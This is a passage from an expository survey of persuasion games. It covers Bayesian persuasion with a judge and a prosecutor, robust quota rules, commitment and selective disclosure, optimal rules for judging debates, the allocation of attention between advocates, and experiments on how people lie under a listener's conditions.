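| Prosecutor knows the truth and can prove it | Nobody | 30 | 100 |
| Judge requires certainty, then prosecutor designs the investigation | Judge, then prosecutor | 30 | 100 |
| Judge requires a probability of 3/4, then prosecutor designs the investigation | Judge, then prosecutor | 40 | 90 |
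| Prosecutor designs the investigation, then judge decides as she sees fit | Prosecutor | 60 | 70 |

When neither the prosecutor nor the judge commits in advance, the result depends on what the prosecutor can prove. If he can claim anything without proof, his claims are cheap talk and the judge ignores them. If he can prove guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, she infers innocence when he offers no proof, so she learns the truth by unravelling, as Grossman's buyer did.

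Commitment helps this judge a great deal because her rule affects which evidence the prosecutor produces. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener also has only two actions but gains nothing from commitment, because the speaker's evidence is fixed and the listener's rule affects only which part of it he shows. The judge has to be bound by her rule, because she would want to convict if the prosecutor brought evidence that made guilt 80 per cent likely.

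### Why a quota is safer than a high bar

Requiring certainty works only if the prosecutor can provide it. Suppose his best test incriminates all the guilty defendants and seven innocent ones. The probability of guilt after an incriminating result is then 30/37, or 81 per cent. A judge who insists on certainty acquits everybody and makes 30 mistakes, whereas convicting on an incriminating result would lead to only seven.

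Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, look for the best rule when the listener knows neither what evidence the speaker could produce nor exactly what the speaker wants. They assume that the speaker shares the listener's aims but also has a bias, independent of the state, towards some actions. In their example, a chief executive has to cut staff, and each division manager designs the evaluation of his own employees. The manager wants the firm to do well, but he may also want a large or small division for its own sake.

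If the chief executive knew the manager's bias and every evaluation plan he could use, she could demand the most informative plan and threaten him with the outcome he likes least if he chose another. Bergemann and colleagues call this the "shoot-the-agent" rule. If she is wrong about which plans are possible, she carries out the threat whatever he does.

A *quota* fixes in advance how often the listener will take each action. The chief executive could announce that she will dismiss 10 per cent of the division's employees whatever the evaluations show, and use the evaluations only to decide which ones. The manager can no longer influence how many people go, so his bias doesn't affect his choice of plan, and he chooses the one that is best for the firm, given the quota.

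The drawback is that 10 per cent may be the wrong number. Bergemann and colleagues measure this loss by *regret*, the difference between what the listener gets and what she could have got if she had known the speaker's aims and the evidence available to him. They proved that the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is always a quota. Under any other rule, the frequency of each action depends on which evidence the speaker produces. A speaker with a strong enough bias may then choose poor evidence because he prefers the frequencies it produces, and a listener who doesn't know the bias can't rule this out.

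Suppose the judge faces a prosecutor who cares about correct verdicts but has an unknown bias. If she always acts on the evidence, her worst-case regret is 30 verdicts in 100, which occurs when the prosecutor could have revealed the truth but revealed nothing because he wanted acquittals. By the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues, her best quota is about 22.5 convictions per 100 defendants, which reduces her worst-case regret to nine verdicts. If the prosecutor can find the truth, she is right 92.5 per cent of the time. If he can't find out anything, she has to choose at random whom to convict and is right only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she had acquitted everybody. The quota is lower than the number of guilty defendants because the prosecutor may be unable to find out anything.

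The quota works less well against Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who cares only about the number of convictions. Once the quota fixes that number, he doesn't mind which investigation he carries out. If he chooses the best one for the judge, the same quota is still optimal. If he chooses the worst one for her, her best quota is the one suited to the poorest evidence he could bring, which here means acquitting everybody. Bergemann and colleagues reach the same conclusion about speakers whose bias can depend on the state in any way.

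### Getting the same result with true statements

A speaker may not need to commit if the listener can verify his statements. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a speaker who learns the state and then makes a statement about it that may be vague but must be true. With only two states, the prosecutor can't get 60 convictions with such statements. He would have to incriminate innocent defendants exactly 3/7 of the time, but if he had a true statement that would convict an innocent defendant, he would use it every time.

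Titova and Zhang proved that the speaker can do as well as he would with commitment if and only if one of his best plans meets two conditions. The plan must make the listener's action certain in each state, and it must give the speaker at least as much in every state as he would get by proving the truth.

The prosecutor can meet both conditions if there is some irrelevant fact about each defendant. Suppose the police arrest equal numbers of innocent people on each day of the week. The prosecutor can then say, "Either this man is guilty or the police arrested him on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday." This is true of all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, so the judge is willing to convict. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions without committing to anything. He can't do better if the judge assumes that a defendant is innocent after any other statement that leaves innocence possible.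 The day of arrest replaces the randomness in his investigation, and he can't change it.

Titova and Zhang showed that when the listener has two actions, a random label of this kind is always enough to make the speaker's preferred outcome an equilibrium. The label isn't needed if the states vary continuously. But there can be other equilibria. In one, the judge assumes innocence unless the prosecutor proves guilt, and the prosecutor gets only 30 convictions. A prosecutor who can commit does not have to worry about which equilibrium the judge will play.

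### Can speakers really commit?

A common objection to Bayesian persuasion is that few speakers can commit themselves as the prosecutor does. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* divides the commitment assumption into three parts: the listener knows how the speaker designed the investigation, the speaker discloses everything he finds, and he can't falsify the results.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption partly by pointing to laws and regulations. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling patients. But people do not always follow such rules. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results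 to US regulators in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 per cent of the trials met the one-year deadline.

Hiding a result does not help a speaker much if the listener knows which investigation he carried out. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that letting the speaker withhold results, but not falsify them, does not change the possible outcomes. If a judge knows that the prosecutor ordered a test but never hears the result, she can infer that it cleared the defendant.

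The judge has a harder problem if the prosecutor can investigate in secret. Suppose he is equally likely to be able to carry out one investigation or two, and shows her only the most incriminating result. If each investigation incriminated 3/7 of innocent people, she would have to discount an incriminating result and would acquit everybody. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* shows how he can still get his 60 convictions by using stricter investigations. If each one incriminates only 32 per cent of innocent people, a prosecutor with one investigation incriminates 32 per cent of them and a prosecutor with two incriminates 54 per cent. The average is 3/7, so the judge's belief after an incriminating result is again 1/2.

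Secret investigations can do more damage when the listener has more than two actions. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the listener chooses 0, 2 or 3, which can stand for the number of units a shop orders. The shop orders two if the probability that the product is good is at least 1/3, and three if it is at least 2/3. If the prior is 1/2, the seller's best test leaves the shop with a belief of 1/3 or 2/3, each half the time, and he sells 2.5 units on average. But when the belief is 1/3, he would like to secretly run another test and report it only if it proves that the product is good. The shop therefore becomes suspicious when it hears nothing more. Dai and colleagues proved that if the shop is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the seller can run, he sells fewer than 2.5 units on average in every equilibrium. If the shop knows the number, he can run that many pointless tests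 and show all the results, which proves that he is hiding nothing.

The prosecutor doesn't have this difficulty, because a secret test could not improve on a conviction or reverse a proof of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow argued that a speaker who has chosen the best possible investigation never wants to look for more information. That is true if he has to report whatever he finds, but the seller would gain by looking further if he could hide bad results.

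*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about sellers like this one, but its main result allows the listener to believe anything after an unexpected disclosure. The shop could still think a product is bad after seeing proof that it is good. If the shop's beliefs must fit the evidence, the seller needs essentially the same condition as in Dai and colleagues' model.

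A speaker may also commit because he expects to deal with the same listener again. Dughmi and Xu point out that he then has to weigh the gain from a misleading report today against his credibility later. A judge who has seen hundreds of cases can tell whether the prosecutor incriminates more than 60 per cent of defendants, even if she never learns who was guilty.

*Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies the case where the listener can check only how often the speaker sends each message. The speaker can then change his test without detection as long as he sends each message as often as before. The prosecutor has no reason to do this, since he cares only about the number of convictions, but a used-car dealer might. If he labels 40 per cent of his cars as good but would rather keep the good ones, he gains by putting the labels on bad cars instead. Buyers who understand this ignore the labels. *Credible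 Persuasion* finds that this problem rules out persuasion in markets with *adverse selection*, where sellers are keenest to sell their worst goods.

Contracts can sometimes replace a commitment to disclose. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that a speaker who can make binding, privately randomised promises of payment can do as well as in suitable versions of Bayesian persuasion, even though nothing binds him to be honest.

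Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication gives a speaker more than Bayesian persuasion does, so their result also limits a speaker who cannot commit. If a judge knows that only 30 of 100 defendants are guilty but convicts more than 60, she must be misinterpreting the evidence, however the prosecutor obtained it.

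## Rules for judging two opposed speakers

So far the listener has heard only one side. Courts and parliaments let an opponent reply, and the opponent can often show what the first speaker would rather hide. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a listener should weigh an argument against the reply when each side has time to make only one argument.

### One fact each

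Their example uses the same five facts as the one-speaker problem, and the listener wants to rule for the side that most of the facts favour. Both debaters know all five facts, and each wants to win even if most of them favour the other. Debater 1 shows one fact that favours him, debater 2 replies with one that favours him, and then the listener decides. Neither can lie or show a fact that helps the other side, and a debater with nothing to show loses.

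The listener makes the fewest errors with a rule like this one:

| Debater 1 shows fact | Debater 2 wins only if he replies with fact | Facts debater 1 needs in order to win this way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Suppose facts 2, 3 and 4 favour debater 1. He opens with fact 3, and the only good reply is fact 4. Debater 2 cannot show fact 4 because it favours debater 1, so debater 1 wins, as he should. The listener has seen that fact 3 favours debater 1 and can infer that fact 4 does too, because debater 2 did not reply with it.

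Debater 1 can therefore win with an opening only if the fact he shows and all the good replies to it favour him. The last column of the table lists these facts for each opening. The listener errs in three of the 32 states. Debater 1 wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 favour him, and when only facts 3 and 4 do. He wrongly loses when facts 1, 3 and 5 favour him, because debater 2 can answer fact 1 with fact 2, and facts 3 and 5 with fact 4.

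Every rule for this kind of debate leads to at least three errors. If some opening had no good reply, debater 1 would win whenever that fact favoured him, and the listener would err in the five states where he has that fact alone or with just one other. If an opening has one good reply, debater 1 wins when both the opening fact and the fact used in the reply favour him, so the listener errs in the state where only those two do. If an opening has two good replies, debater 1 needs three facts to win with it, so he never wins wrongly that way.

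The listener would like every opening to require three facts, but debater 1 has only five openings, and there are ten states in which exactly three facts favour him. An opening that requires three facts wins in only one of these states, while an opening that requires a pair wins in three. The table below counts the errors for each possible number of pairs.

| Openings that win with a pair | Wrong wins for debater 1 | Three-fact states he can win, at most | Errors, at least |
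|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 3 |
| 4 or more | 4 or more | 10 | 4 |

Three pairs win in at most eight of these states rather than nine, because two of the pairs must share a fact and so both win in the same state. The table also shows that a listener can make all three errors in favour of debater 1, for example by letting him win with {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {4, 5}, {1, 3, 5} or {2, 3, 5}.

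### Why the reply should come second

When one debater shows two facts and the other stays silent, the listener makes at least four errors. If the opponent replies instead, the listener can make one fewer error, because he can require three facts although he sees only one from each side.

The listener does worse if both debaters choose their facts at the same time. Glazer and Rubinstein show that he then makes at least five errors. He can keep the number to five by arranging the facts in a circle and ruling for debater 2 only if the two facts shown are neighbours. Suppose only facts 1 and 2 favour debater 1. Debater 2 can beat fact 1 with fact 5, and fact 2 with fact 3, but he doesn't know which one debater 1 will show. Both have to guess, and debater 1 wrongly wins half the time. If debater 2 could wait for debater 1's choice, he would always win in this state. The same thing happens in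 ten states, each of which counts as half an error, so the total is five.

The listener could also hear one fact from debater 1 and then decide, based on that fact, which debater should show the second. The smallest number of errors is still three.

### Why a reply's strength depends on the argument

Under the best rule, which of two facts wins can depend on the order in which the debaters present them. If debater 1 shows fact 1 and debater 2 replies with fact 3, debater 1 wins. Debater 1 also wins if the two facts are swapped. With facts 4 and 5, the second speaker wins in either order.

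Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one pair of facts, like 1 and 3, neither of which is a good reply to the other. In an optimal rule, each of the five openings has one or two good replies, and at least two openings have only one. This gives at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 combinations of an opening and a good reply. There are ten pairs of facts, so in at least two pairs neither fact is a good reply to the other.

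If the listener required that, in any pair of facts, at least one be a good reply to the other, he would make at least five errors, more than if he heard only one debater. This is because each good reply he adds makes it harder for debater 1 to win with the opening it answers, and he would have to add so many that debater 1 would often lose when he should win.

The facts are equally good evidence, and the listener learns nothing about one from another. A reply is strong or weak only because the listener uses it to test whether other facts also favour debater 1.

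### Would the listener keep to the table?

The rule in the table is credible. Suppose debater 1 opens with the lowest-numbered fact that debater 2 can't answer or, if there is none, the lowest-numbered fact in his own favour. Debater 2 gives his lowest-numbered good reply or, if he has none, the lowest-numbered fact in his own favour.

If the listener then hears fact 1 followed by fact 3, he can infer that fact 2 favours debater 1, since debater 2 would otherwise have shown it. Facts 1 and 2 favour debater 1 and fact 3 does not, so debater 1 should win unless both remaining facts are against him, and the chance that he is right is 3/4. If debater 2 replies with fact 2 instead, debater 1 is right in only one of the five states that could have led to this exchange. In both cases the listener wants to follow the table.

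Glazer and Rubinstein also describe an equilibrium that seems more natural but leads to more errors. Debater 1 shows the first fact in his favour, and debater 2 replies with the next fact in his own favour. The listener assumes that each would have shown an earlier fact if he could. If debater 1 shows fact 1 and debater 2 replies with fact 3, the listener infers that fact 2 favours debater 1. The listener rules for the debater with more facts known to be in his favour, or for debater 1 if the numbers are equal.

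This listener draws correct conclusions about the facts the debaters skipped but still makes seven errors. For example, if debater 2 answers fact 1 with fact 2, the listener knows one fact on each side and rules for debater 1, although debater 1 has a majority in only four of the eight possible states.

### What people think is a good reply

Students in the surveys that led to this model tended to prefer a reply close to the argument it answered, even when closeness was irrelevant to the question. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just proved that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students have time to reply with good news from only one of Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Another group got the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok.

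A third question asked which of two television channels was better. The opponent cites an expert's report that favours his channel on Tuesday, and the student can reply with a report favouring the other channel on Wednesday or on Thursday. In a later paper on the pragmatics of debate, Glazer and Rubinstein added a question about a band. Michael says the band is good and praises the musician on the far left. The student can reply that the musician next to him was terrible, or that the fourth musician from the left was terrible.

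| Argument to answer | Closest reply | Other replies offered | Students | Chose the closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | Manila | Three cities | 38 | 50% |
| Amsterdam | Brussels | Three cities | 62 | 78% |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | 58 | 69% |
| Musician on the far left | His neighbour | Fourth from the left | Not reported | 66% |

No other city got more than 21 per cent of the answers to the Bangkok question. Students might have thought that schools in neighbouring countries improve or decline together. The television question matters because it is harder to see why a channel's quality on Wednesday should be better evidence than its quality on Thursday of how good it is on Tuesday.

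One explanation is that people treat skipping a fact as an admission that it is unfavourable. A debater who answers an argument about Tuesday with one about Thursday seems to concede that Wednesday was bad for him, and one who criticises the fourth musician seems to concede that the second and third were good. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this need not be a fallacy, since under their best rule, too, a reply's strength depends on the argument it answers.

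The surveys only modestly support this explanation. The samples are small, and the students chose a reply but did not judge anyone else's debate. Their answers also fit the natural equilibrium, in which the listener makes seven errors, better than they fit the table, in which facts 3 and 5 are equally good replies to fact 2. Glazer and Rubinstein called for more experiments.

People may also avoid the best rule because it is hard to put into words. In the later paper, Glazer and Rubinstein suppose the facts are the opinions of five people and work out the best rule when the listener can describe these people only in certain ways.

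| What the rule can refer to | Best rule: debater 2 must reply with | Errors out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person by name | One of the people listed in a table | 3 |
| Whether a person is next to another in a row | A neighbour | 5 |
| One single person and two couples | The partner of a married person; anyone married beats the single person | 6 |
| Three men and two women | Someone of the same sex | 7 |
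| Who ranks above whom | Someone of higher rank | 10 |

In the last case, debater 1 wins only if the highest-ranked person supports him, so the listener does no better than by asking that person alone. If the listener heard only one debater and asked for two opinions from people of the same sex, he would make four errors. Every rule in the table that doesn't use names leads to more. A second speaker therefore helps in this example only if everybody can learn an arbitrary table.

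### Letting debaters make claims

The errors come partly from limits on what the debaters may say. If debater 1 can make a claim without proving it, the listener can ask him to name three facts that favour him and rule for him unless debater 2 shows that one of them does not. If at least three facts favour debater 1, he names three of them and debater 2 cannot refute any. If fewer than three do, any list of three contains at least one that debater 2 can refute. The listener never errs, and he checks at most one fact.

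Glazer and Rubinstein also find a rule without errors that uses only proof, provided that debater 1 may show a fact that counts against him. The facts are again in a circle. If he shows a fact in his favour, debater 2 must reply with one of the next two. If he concedes a fact, debater 2 must reply with the one before it or one of the two after it. For example, if facts 1, 2 and 4 favour debater 1, he concedes fact 5, and debater 2 can't reply with fact 4, 1 or 2. Debater 1 now has ten openings instead of five, one for each way that exactly three facts can favour him.

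Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study a listener who hears several informed speakers in turn and knows little about their preferences or strategies. They find that he can still reach the right conclusion with very limited proof if he knows that the speakers want different things from him, because one of them will then want to correct any mistake he makes. In the debate over a list of three facts, for example, the listener believes debater 1 unless debater 2 refutes him, and debater 2 always wants to refute a false list.

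Opposition can also make up for a listener's lack of sophistication. In the unravelling argument, a buyer has to understand that a silent seller is hiding bad news. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition between speakers can reduce or remove the need for such reasoning, and for prior knowledge of the subject, if their interests are opposed enough. For example, a buyer who naively assumes that a silent seller's goods are average will learn the truth if a rival can prove that they are bad. In other settings the listener needs to be sceptical as well, for example when the rival profits from the same mistake and so has no reason to correct it.

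These arguments require somebody to have the proof. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) considers an arbitrator who decides how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. Each party may have evidence that the right amount is above or below certain levels, which he can withhold but not forge. The arbitrator can't verify how much either party knows, so a silent party may have no evidence, and the unravelling argument fails. Shin finds equilibria in which each party reports only the evidence that helps him.

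The arbitrator then has to decide what to infer when neither side proves anything. Suppose the plaintiff deserves compensation half the time. If he does, he can prove it nine times out of ten. If he doesn't, the defendant can prove he doesn't half the time. When neither has proof, the chance that the plaintiff is in the right is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 1/6, so the arbitrator should rule for the defendant. The plaintiff has the burden of proof because he would probably have had evidence if he were right.

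### Which side has more to choose from

In the five-fact problem, a debater who should win may have only one more fact than his opponent. The listener can do much better when the gap is larger. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, use the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. There have been 40 such rises among 200 historical periods. Either 32 went with higher productivity and eight with lower, or the reverse, and the politician considers the two possibilities equally likely.

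A listener asks two economists on opposite sides of a question for four examples each, and she has time to check all eight. Both economists can find four true examples, so she learns nothing when they do. If she could check nine from each, she would ask for nine, and only the economist who is right could supply them.

With four, she can still test how many examples each economist has to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer suggest that she might prefer examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some from such countries. The listener in the one-speaker problem used an irrelevant grouping similarly.

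A more systematic method is to randomly rank every set of four examples that either economist could submit, announce the ranking, and rule for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist then submits his highest-ranked set. The one with 32 examples can make 35,960 sets of four and the one with eight can make only 70, so the chance that the weaker side has the top-ranked set overall is 70/36,030, or about 0.2 per cent.

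Asking for sets matters because it magnifies the difference between the economists.

| Examples requested from each | Sets available with 32 examples | Sets available with 8 examples | Average chance that the wrong economist wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

This method works even if neither economist knows what the other can submit, since each picks his highest-ranked set. If they do know, the politician can do better by *highlighting* sets at random. She goes through all 65 million possible sets of four periods, once for each economist, and highlights each with a probability of about 0.45 per cent. For every pair of highlighted sets, one from each economist, she tosses a coin to decide which would win. She announces the highlighted sets and the results of these tosses in advance. An economist who submits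 a highlighted set beats one who does not. If neither submits one, she tosses a coin.

The economist with 32 examples, the stronger side, will have about 162 highlighted sets to choose from, and the weaker side will have 0.3 on average. About 73 per cent of the time the weaker side has none, and the stronger side wins with any highlighted set. If the weaker side has one, each of the stronger side's sets has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. If the weaker side has three, the stronger side needs a set that beats all three, and each of its sets has a 1/8 chance of doing so. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the politician can keep the chance of choosing the wrong economist below 0.000035.

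The stronger economist can't tell which of his sets would beat all of his opponent's unless he knows which sets the opponent could submit. If the side that should win has at least m options and the other has at most n, the smallest possible error falls faster than any power of n/m when the economists know each other's options. Otherwise it may fall only in proportion to n/m, because in some problems no rule brings the error below n/(2m).

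Having more arguments can even hurt the debater who should win if he cannot see his opponent's. Suppose the arguments are rock, paper and scissors. The debater who should lose has one of them at random, and the debater who should win has only the one that beats it. If the listener judges by the usual rules of the game, he never errs. If the debater who should win has all three arguments instead, he no longer knows which one his opponent has, and the listener errs with probability at least 1/6 under any rule.

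These error rates are impressive, but they depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet. The politician's table of results has 65 million rows and 65 million columns, and the economists have to search it for their best reply. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe such rules briefly and whether debaters would respond well to a compressed version. The method also measures only how many arguments a side has. If one side has many true examples but the other is right, the politician will reliably choose the wrong side.

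### Why lotteries help and perfect rules are hard to find

With one speaker, the listener never needs to decide by lottery when the speaker chooses what to show. With two, he sometimes does. Heckett and Conitzer prove this with an example that has four arguments, called 0, 1, 2 and 3. Ninety per cent of the time, the debaters have one argument each from the first three, and the listener has to treat these like rock, paper and scissors to get the right result. There are also two rare cases:

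- With probability 0.06, the debater who should win has arguments 0, 1 and 2, and his opponent has all four.
- With probability 0.04, the debater who should win has only argument 3, and his opponent has arguments 0, 1 and 2.

If argument 3 always beats the others, the wrong debater wins whenever the more common of the rare cases occurs, and the error probability is 0.06. If it always loses to them, he wins whenever the other rare case occurs, and he can win at least a third of the time in the more common one by choosing at random among the first three arguments, so the error probability is at least 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. No rule without lotteries has an error probability below 0.056. But if the listener tosses a coin whenever argument 3 meets one of the others, the wrong debater wins half the time in each rare case, and the error probability is 0.05.

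The method for removing lotteries in the one-speaker problem doesn't work here because changing one entry of the table may lead both debaters to choose different arguments, and the debaters may themselves choose at random.

Finding a good rule is also harder with two speakers than with one. With one speaker, a rule without errors exists if, in every case where the request is justified, the speaker can make a statement that is unavailable in every case where it is unjustified. This is easy to check. With two speakers, Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a rule without errors exists is NP-complete, even when the problem lists every state and every available argument.

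Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which offers several conditions, such as "x is true or y is false". The task is to choose values so that every clause has at least one true condition. This problem, called *satisfiability*, is a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

For each variable, there is a state in which debater 1 should win. He can say that the variable is true or false, and debater 2 can point to the variable in any clause. Debater 1 is sure to win only if one value beats everything debater 2 can say, so a perfect rule must favour one value for each variable.

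For each clause, there is a state in which debater 2 should win. He can point to any variable in the clause, and debater 1 can reply only with values that violate the clause's conditions. Debater 2 can win by pointing to a variable whose favoured value under the rule satisfies the clause. If there is no such variable, debater 1 can answer anything debater 2 says. So a perfect rule exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and anyone who found the rule could read the solution from it.

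Choosing among the possible rules is difficult, but checking a rule is much easier. The listener can use a linear programme to work out each debater's chance of winning in each state, then add up the errors. Particular cases can still have good solutions, as the politician's highlighted sets show.

### How much attention each side should get

The politician decides in advance how to judge what she reads, but many listeners average what they see. An institution such as a news site or a policy panel can influence these listeners only by deciding how much space each side gets. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study how the institution should divide that space between two advocates who choose which results to publish.

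Suppose two advocates each have 100 studies of a policy's effect. In each set, a fifth of the studies estimate the effect at 9 and the rest at 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the audience to believe the effect is large, and the other wants it to believe the effect is small. If both have room for the same number of studies, the first shows only 9s, and the second shows only 4s, an audience that averages what it sees will conclude that the effect is 6.5.

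The institution can avoid this by giving every study its own slot before anyone knows the results. An advocate may leave a slot empty, but he can't use it for another study. The first advocate then publishes his 20 studies with a 9, and the second publishes his 80 with a 4. The audience sees 100 studies with an average of 5, which is correct. Both advocates have the same opportunity to publish, even though they publish different numbers of studies, and each result gets attention in proportion to how common it is.

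The equilibrium doesn't depend on the advocates' knowing the true average. A study raises the audience's estimate if its result is above the current estimate and lowers it if below. The first advocate therefore publishes everything above the estimate and the second everything below it. If the estimate is c and both sides have equal space, their influence balances when

(1/2)(1/5)(9 − c) = (1/2)(4/5)(c − 4),

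which gives c = 5. If the first advocate had twice as much space as the second, the estimate would rise to about 5.7. Cao and Sun prove that there is only one possible estimate in equilibrium for any set of studies and any division of space.

Equal space gives the right answer in large samples whenever both advocates draw their studies from the same population, even a lopsided one. The results above an average exceed it by the same total amount as the results below fall short, so the two sides' selections cancel out. Aiming for equal numbers of published studies would be a mistake, because in the example it would give the 20 studies with a 9 as much total weight as the 80 with a 4.

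Giving two advocates equal space may be wrong if their studies differ. Suppose the true effect is either 4 or 6, with a probability of 0.8 that it is 6. The first advocate's results vary more if the effect is 4, and the second's vary more if it is 6. The advocate whose results vary more has more extreme ones to publish and so pulls the audience's estimate further. With equal space, the audience estimates 4.3 when the true effect is 4 and 5.7 when it is 6.

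If the institution knew that the effect was 4, it would give the first advocate 31 per cent of the space, and if it knew that the effect was 6, it would give him 69 per cent. Since it has to decide before it knows the effect, its best choice is 61 per cent. The audience then concludes that the effect is 4.48 when it is 4, and 5.87 when it is 6. The average squared error is about a third lower than with equal space.

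The audience in this model never asks why slots are empty. In the first example, a more careful audience could see that the first advocate left 80 slots empty and infer that those studies found a 4. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people trust selected evidence too much, but acknowledge that these do not show that people ignore selection completely. Their result also requires that the institution can list the studies in advance and stop an advocate from splitting one study into several.

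Selection also makes the audience's estimate less precise, however the space is divided. The published studies still average out correctly in large samples. But if the results are spread evenly over a range and both sides have equal space and equally many studies, the variance of the estimate is 25 per cent higher than if both advocates had published everything.

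## How people and language models behave in persuasion games

Most of the rules so far assume that a speaker always finds his best statement and that a listener works out what it implies. People may do neither, and a listener can sometimes benefit from a speaker's limitations.

### Conditions that only some speakers can exploit

Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) open *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* with a story about a customer at a Tel Aviv bar. The hostess said the bar was full and only people meeting a friend inside could still get in. The customer then claimed to have a friend inside, and later admitted that without her explanation it would have been hard to know which lie to tell. The listener in the paper cannot check the speaker's claims, so in earlier models he would learn nothing from them. In this model, however, the speaker finds it hard to invent a good lie,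 and he starts from the truth when he tries.

The listener commits to a *codex*, a list of conditions such as "if you answer yes to the first question, you must answer yes to the second". No two conditions may require opposite answers from the same person. The speaker has a *profile* of true answers and reports it if it satisfies the codex. Otherwise he looks at the conditions it breaks and changes the answers that break them, while keeping the answers that made those conditions apply. He reports the new profile if it satisfies the whole codex. If it doesn't, he goes back to his true answers and tries another broken condition, and he gives up when none are left.

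Suppose an employer asks candidates whether they feel positive or negative about each of three plans, and wants only people who feel the same about all three. He could use any of these codexes:

- **Anchor:** your second and third answers must match your first.
- **Chain:** your second answer must match your first, and your third must match your second.
- **Circle:** the plans stand in a circle, and if your answers about two neighbouring plans differ, your answer about the next plan must match the later of the two.

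All three codexes accept the same two profiles, and a candidate who could calculate freely would satisfy any of them by answering "positive" three times. Under the anchor codex, every candidate passes by keeping his first answer and changing the others to match. Under the chain codex, a candidate whose true answers are positive, negative and negative breaks only the condition on his second answer. When he corrects it, his third answer no longer matches, so he fails. The candidate with the opposite answers also fails, but the other four inconsistent candidates pass.

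Under the circle codex, each inconsistent candidate breaks exactly one condition. When he corrects that answer, he breaks another.

| True answers | Answer he changes | Profile he tries |
|---|---|---|
| + − − | Second | + + − |
| + + − | First | − + − |
| − + − | Third | − + + |
| − + + | Second | − − + |
| − − + | First | + − + |
| + − + | Third | + − − |

Each lie matches the true answers of another inconsistent candidate, so nobody in the table gets in. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies". They proved that a codex can accept every justified speaker who tells the truth, and nobody else, exactly when every unjustified profile has a path to a closed loop of unjustified profiles. Each step on the path must change one answer and lead to another unjustified profile. With three or more questions, such a codex always exists if there are fewer justified profiles than questions.

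If most profiles are justified, the listener may have to make honest people exaggerate. Suppose he wants to accept anyone with at least two favourable facts out of three. He can accept only claims of three, and word the conditions so that they lead every speaker to claim one more favourable fact than he has. A speaker with two then claims three and succeeds, while a speaker with one claims two and fails. The listener never errs, although he checks nothing. If speakers could lie without difficulty, a listener who could check one fact would err with probability 3/16 even under the best rule.

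No codex can pick out the speakers with exactly one favourable fact out of three. A speaker with none must break some condition, and by changing one answer to satisfy it he can claim to have exactly one. He succeeds if the listener accepts that claim. If the listener refuses it, the codex has to lead a speaker for whom the claim is true to another acceptable claim, and the speaker with none can follow the same condition there.

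### How well people lie under a codex

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the model online with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. Participants said whether they usually go to bed before or after midnight, whether they prefer cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether their birthday falls on an odd or even day. They then imagined that they could enter a lottery if their answers to the same questions satisfied six conditions, and that nobody could check the answers. One condition was that anyone who goes to bed before midnight and prefers chocolate cake must have a birthday on an even day.

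Two of the eight possible profiles satisfied all the conditions, so random answers would succeed a quarter of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein tried three codexes, here labelled A, B and C. The table gives the success rate of each group of participants. Its last two columns are about a listener who wants to accept everyone the model predicts will succeed. They compare his errors with those he would make by treating everybody alike.

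| Codex | Truth satisfies it | Model predicts a successful lie | Model predicts failure | Errors with the codex | Errors if he treats everybody alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% of 104 | 54% of 180 | 36% of 261 | 36% | 48% |
| B | 88% of 52 | 63% of 123 | 45% of 65 | 34% | 27% |
| C | 81% of 26 | – | 34% of 100 | 31% | 21% |

People's true answers affected how well they could lie. Under codex A, the typical successful participant took 125 seconds if they could tell the truth and 317 seconds if the model predicted they would fail. Of the 97 people who lied successfully as the model predicted, 68 per cent gave exactly the answers the conditions led them to.

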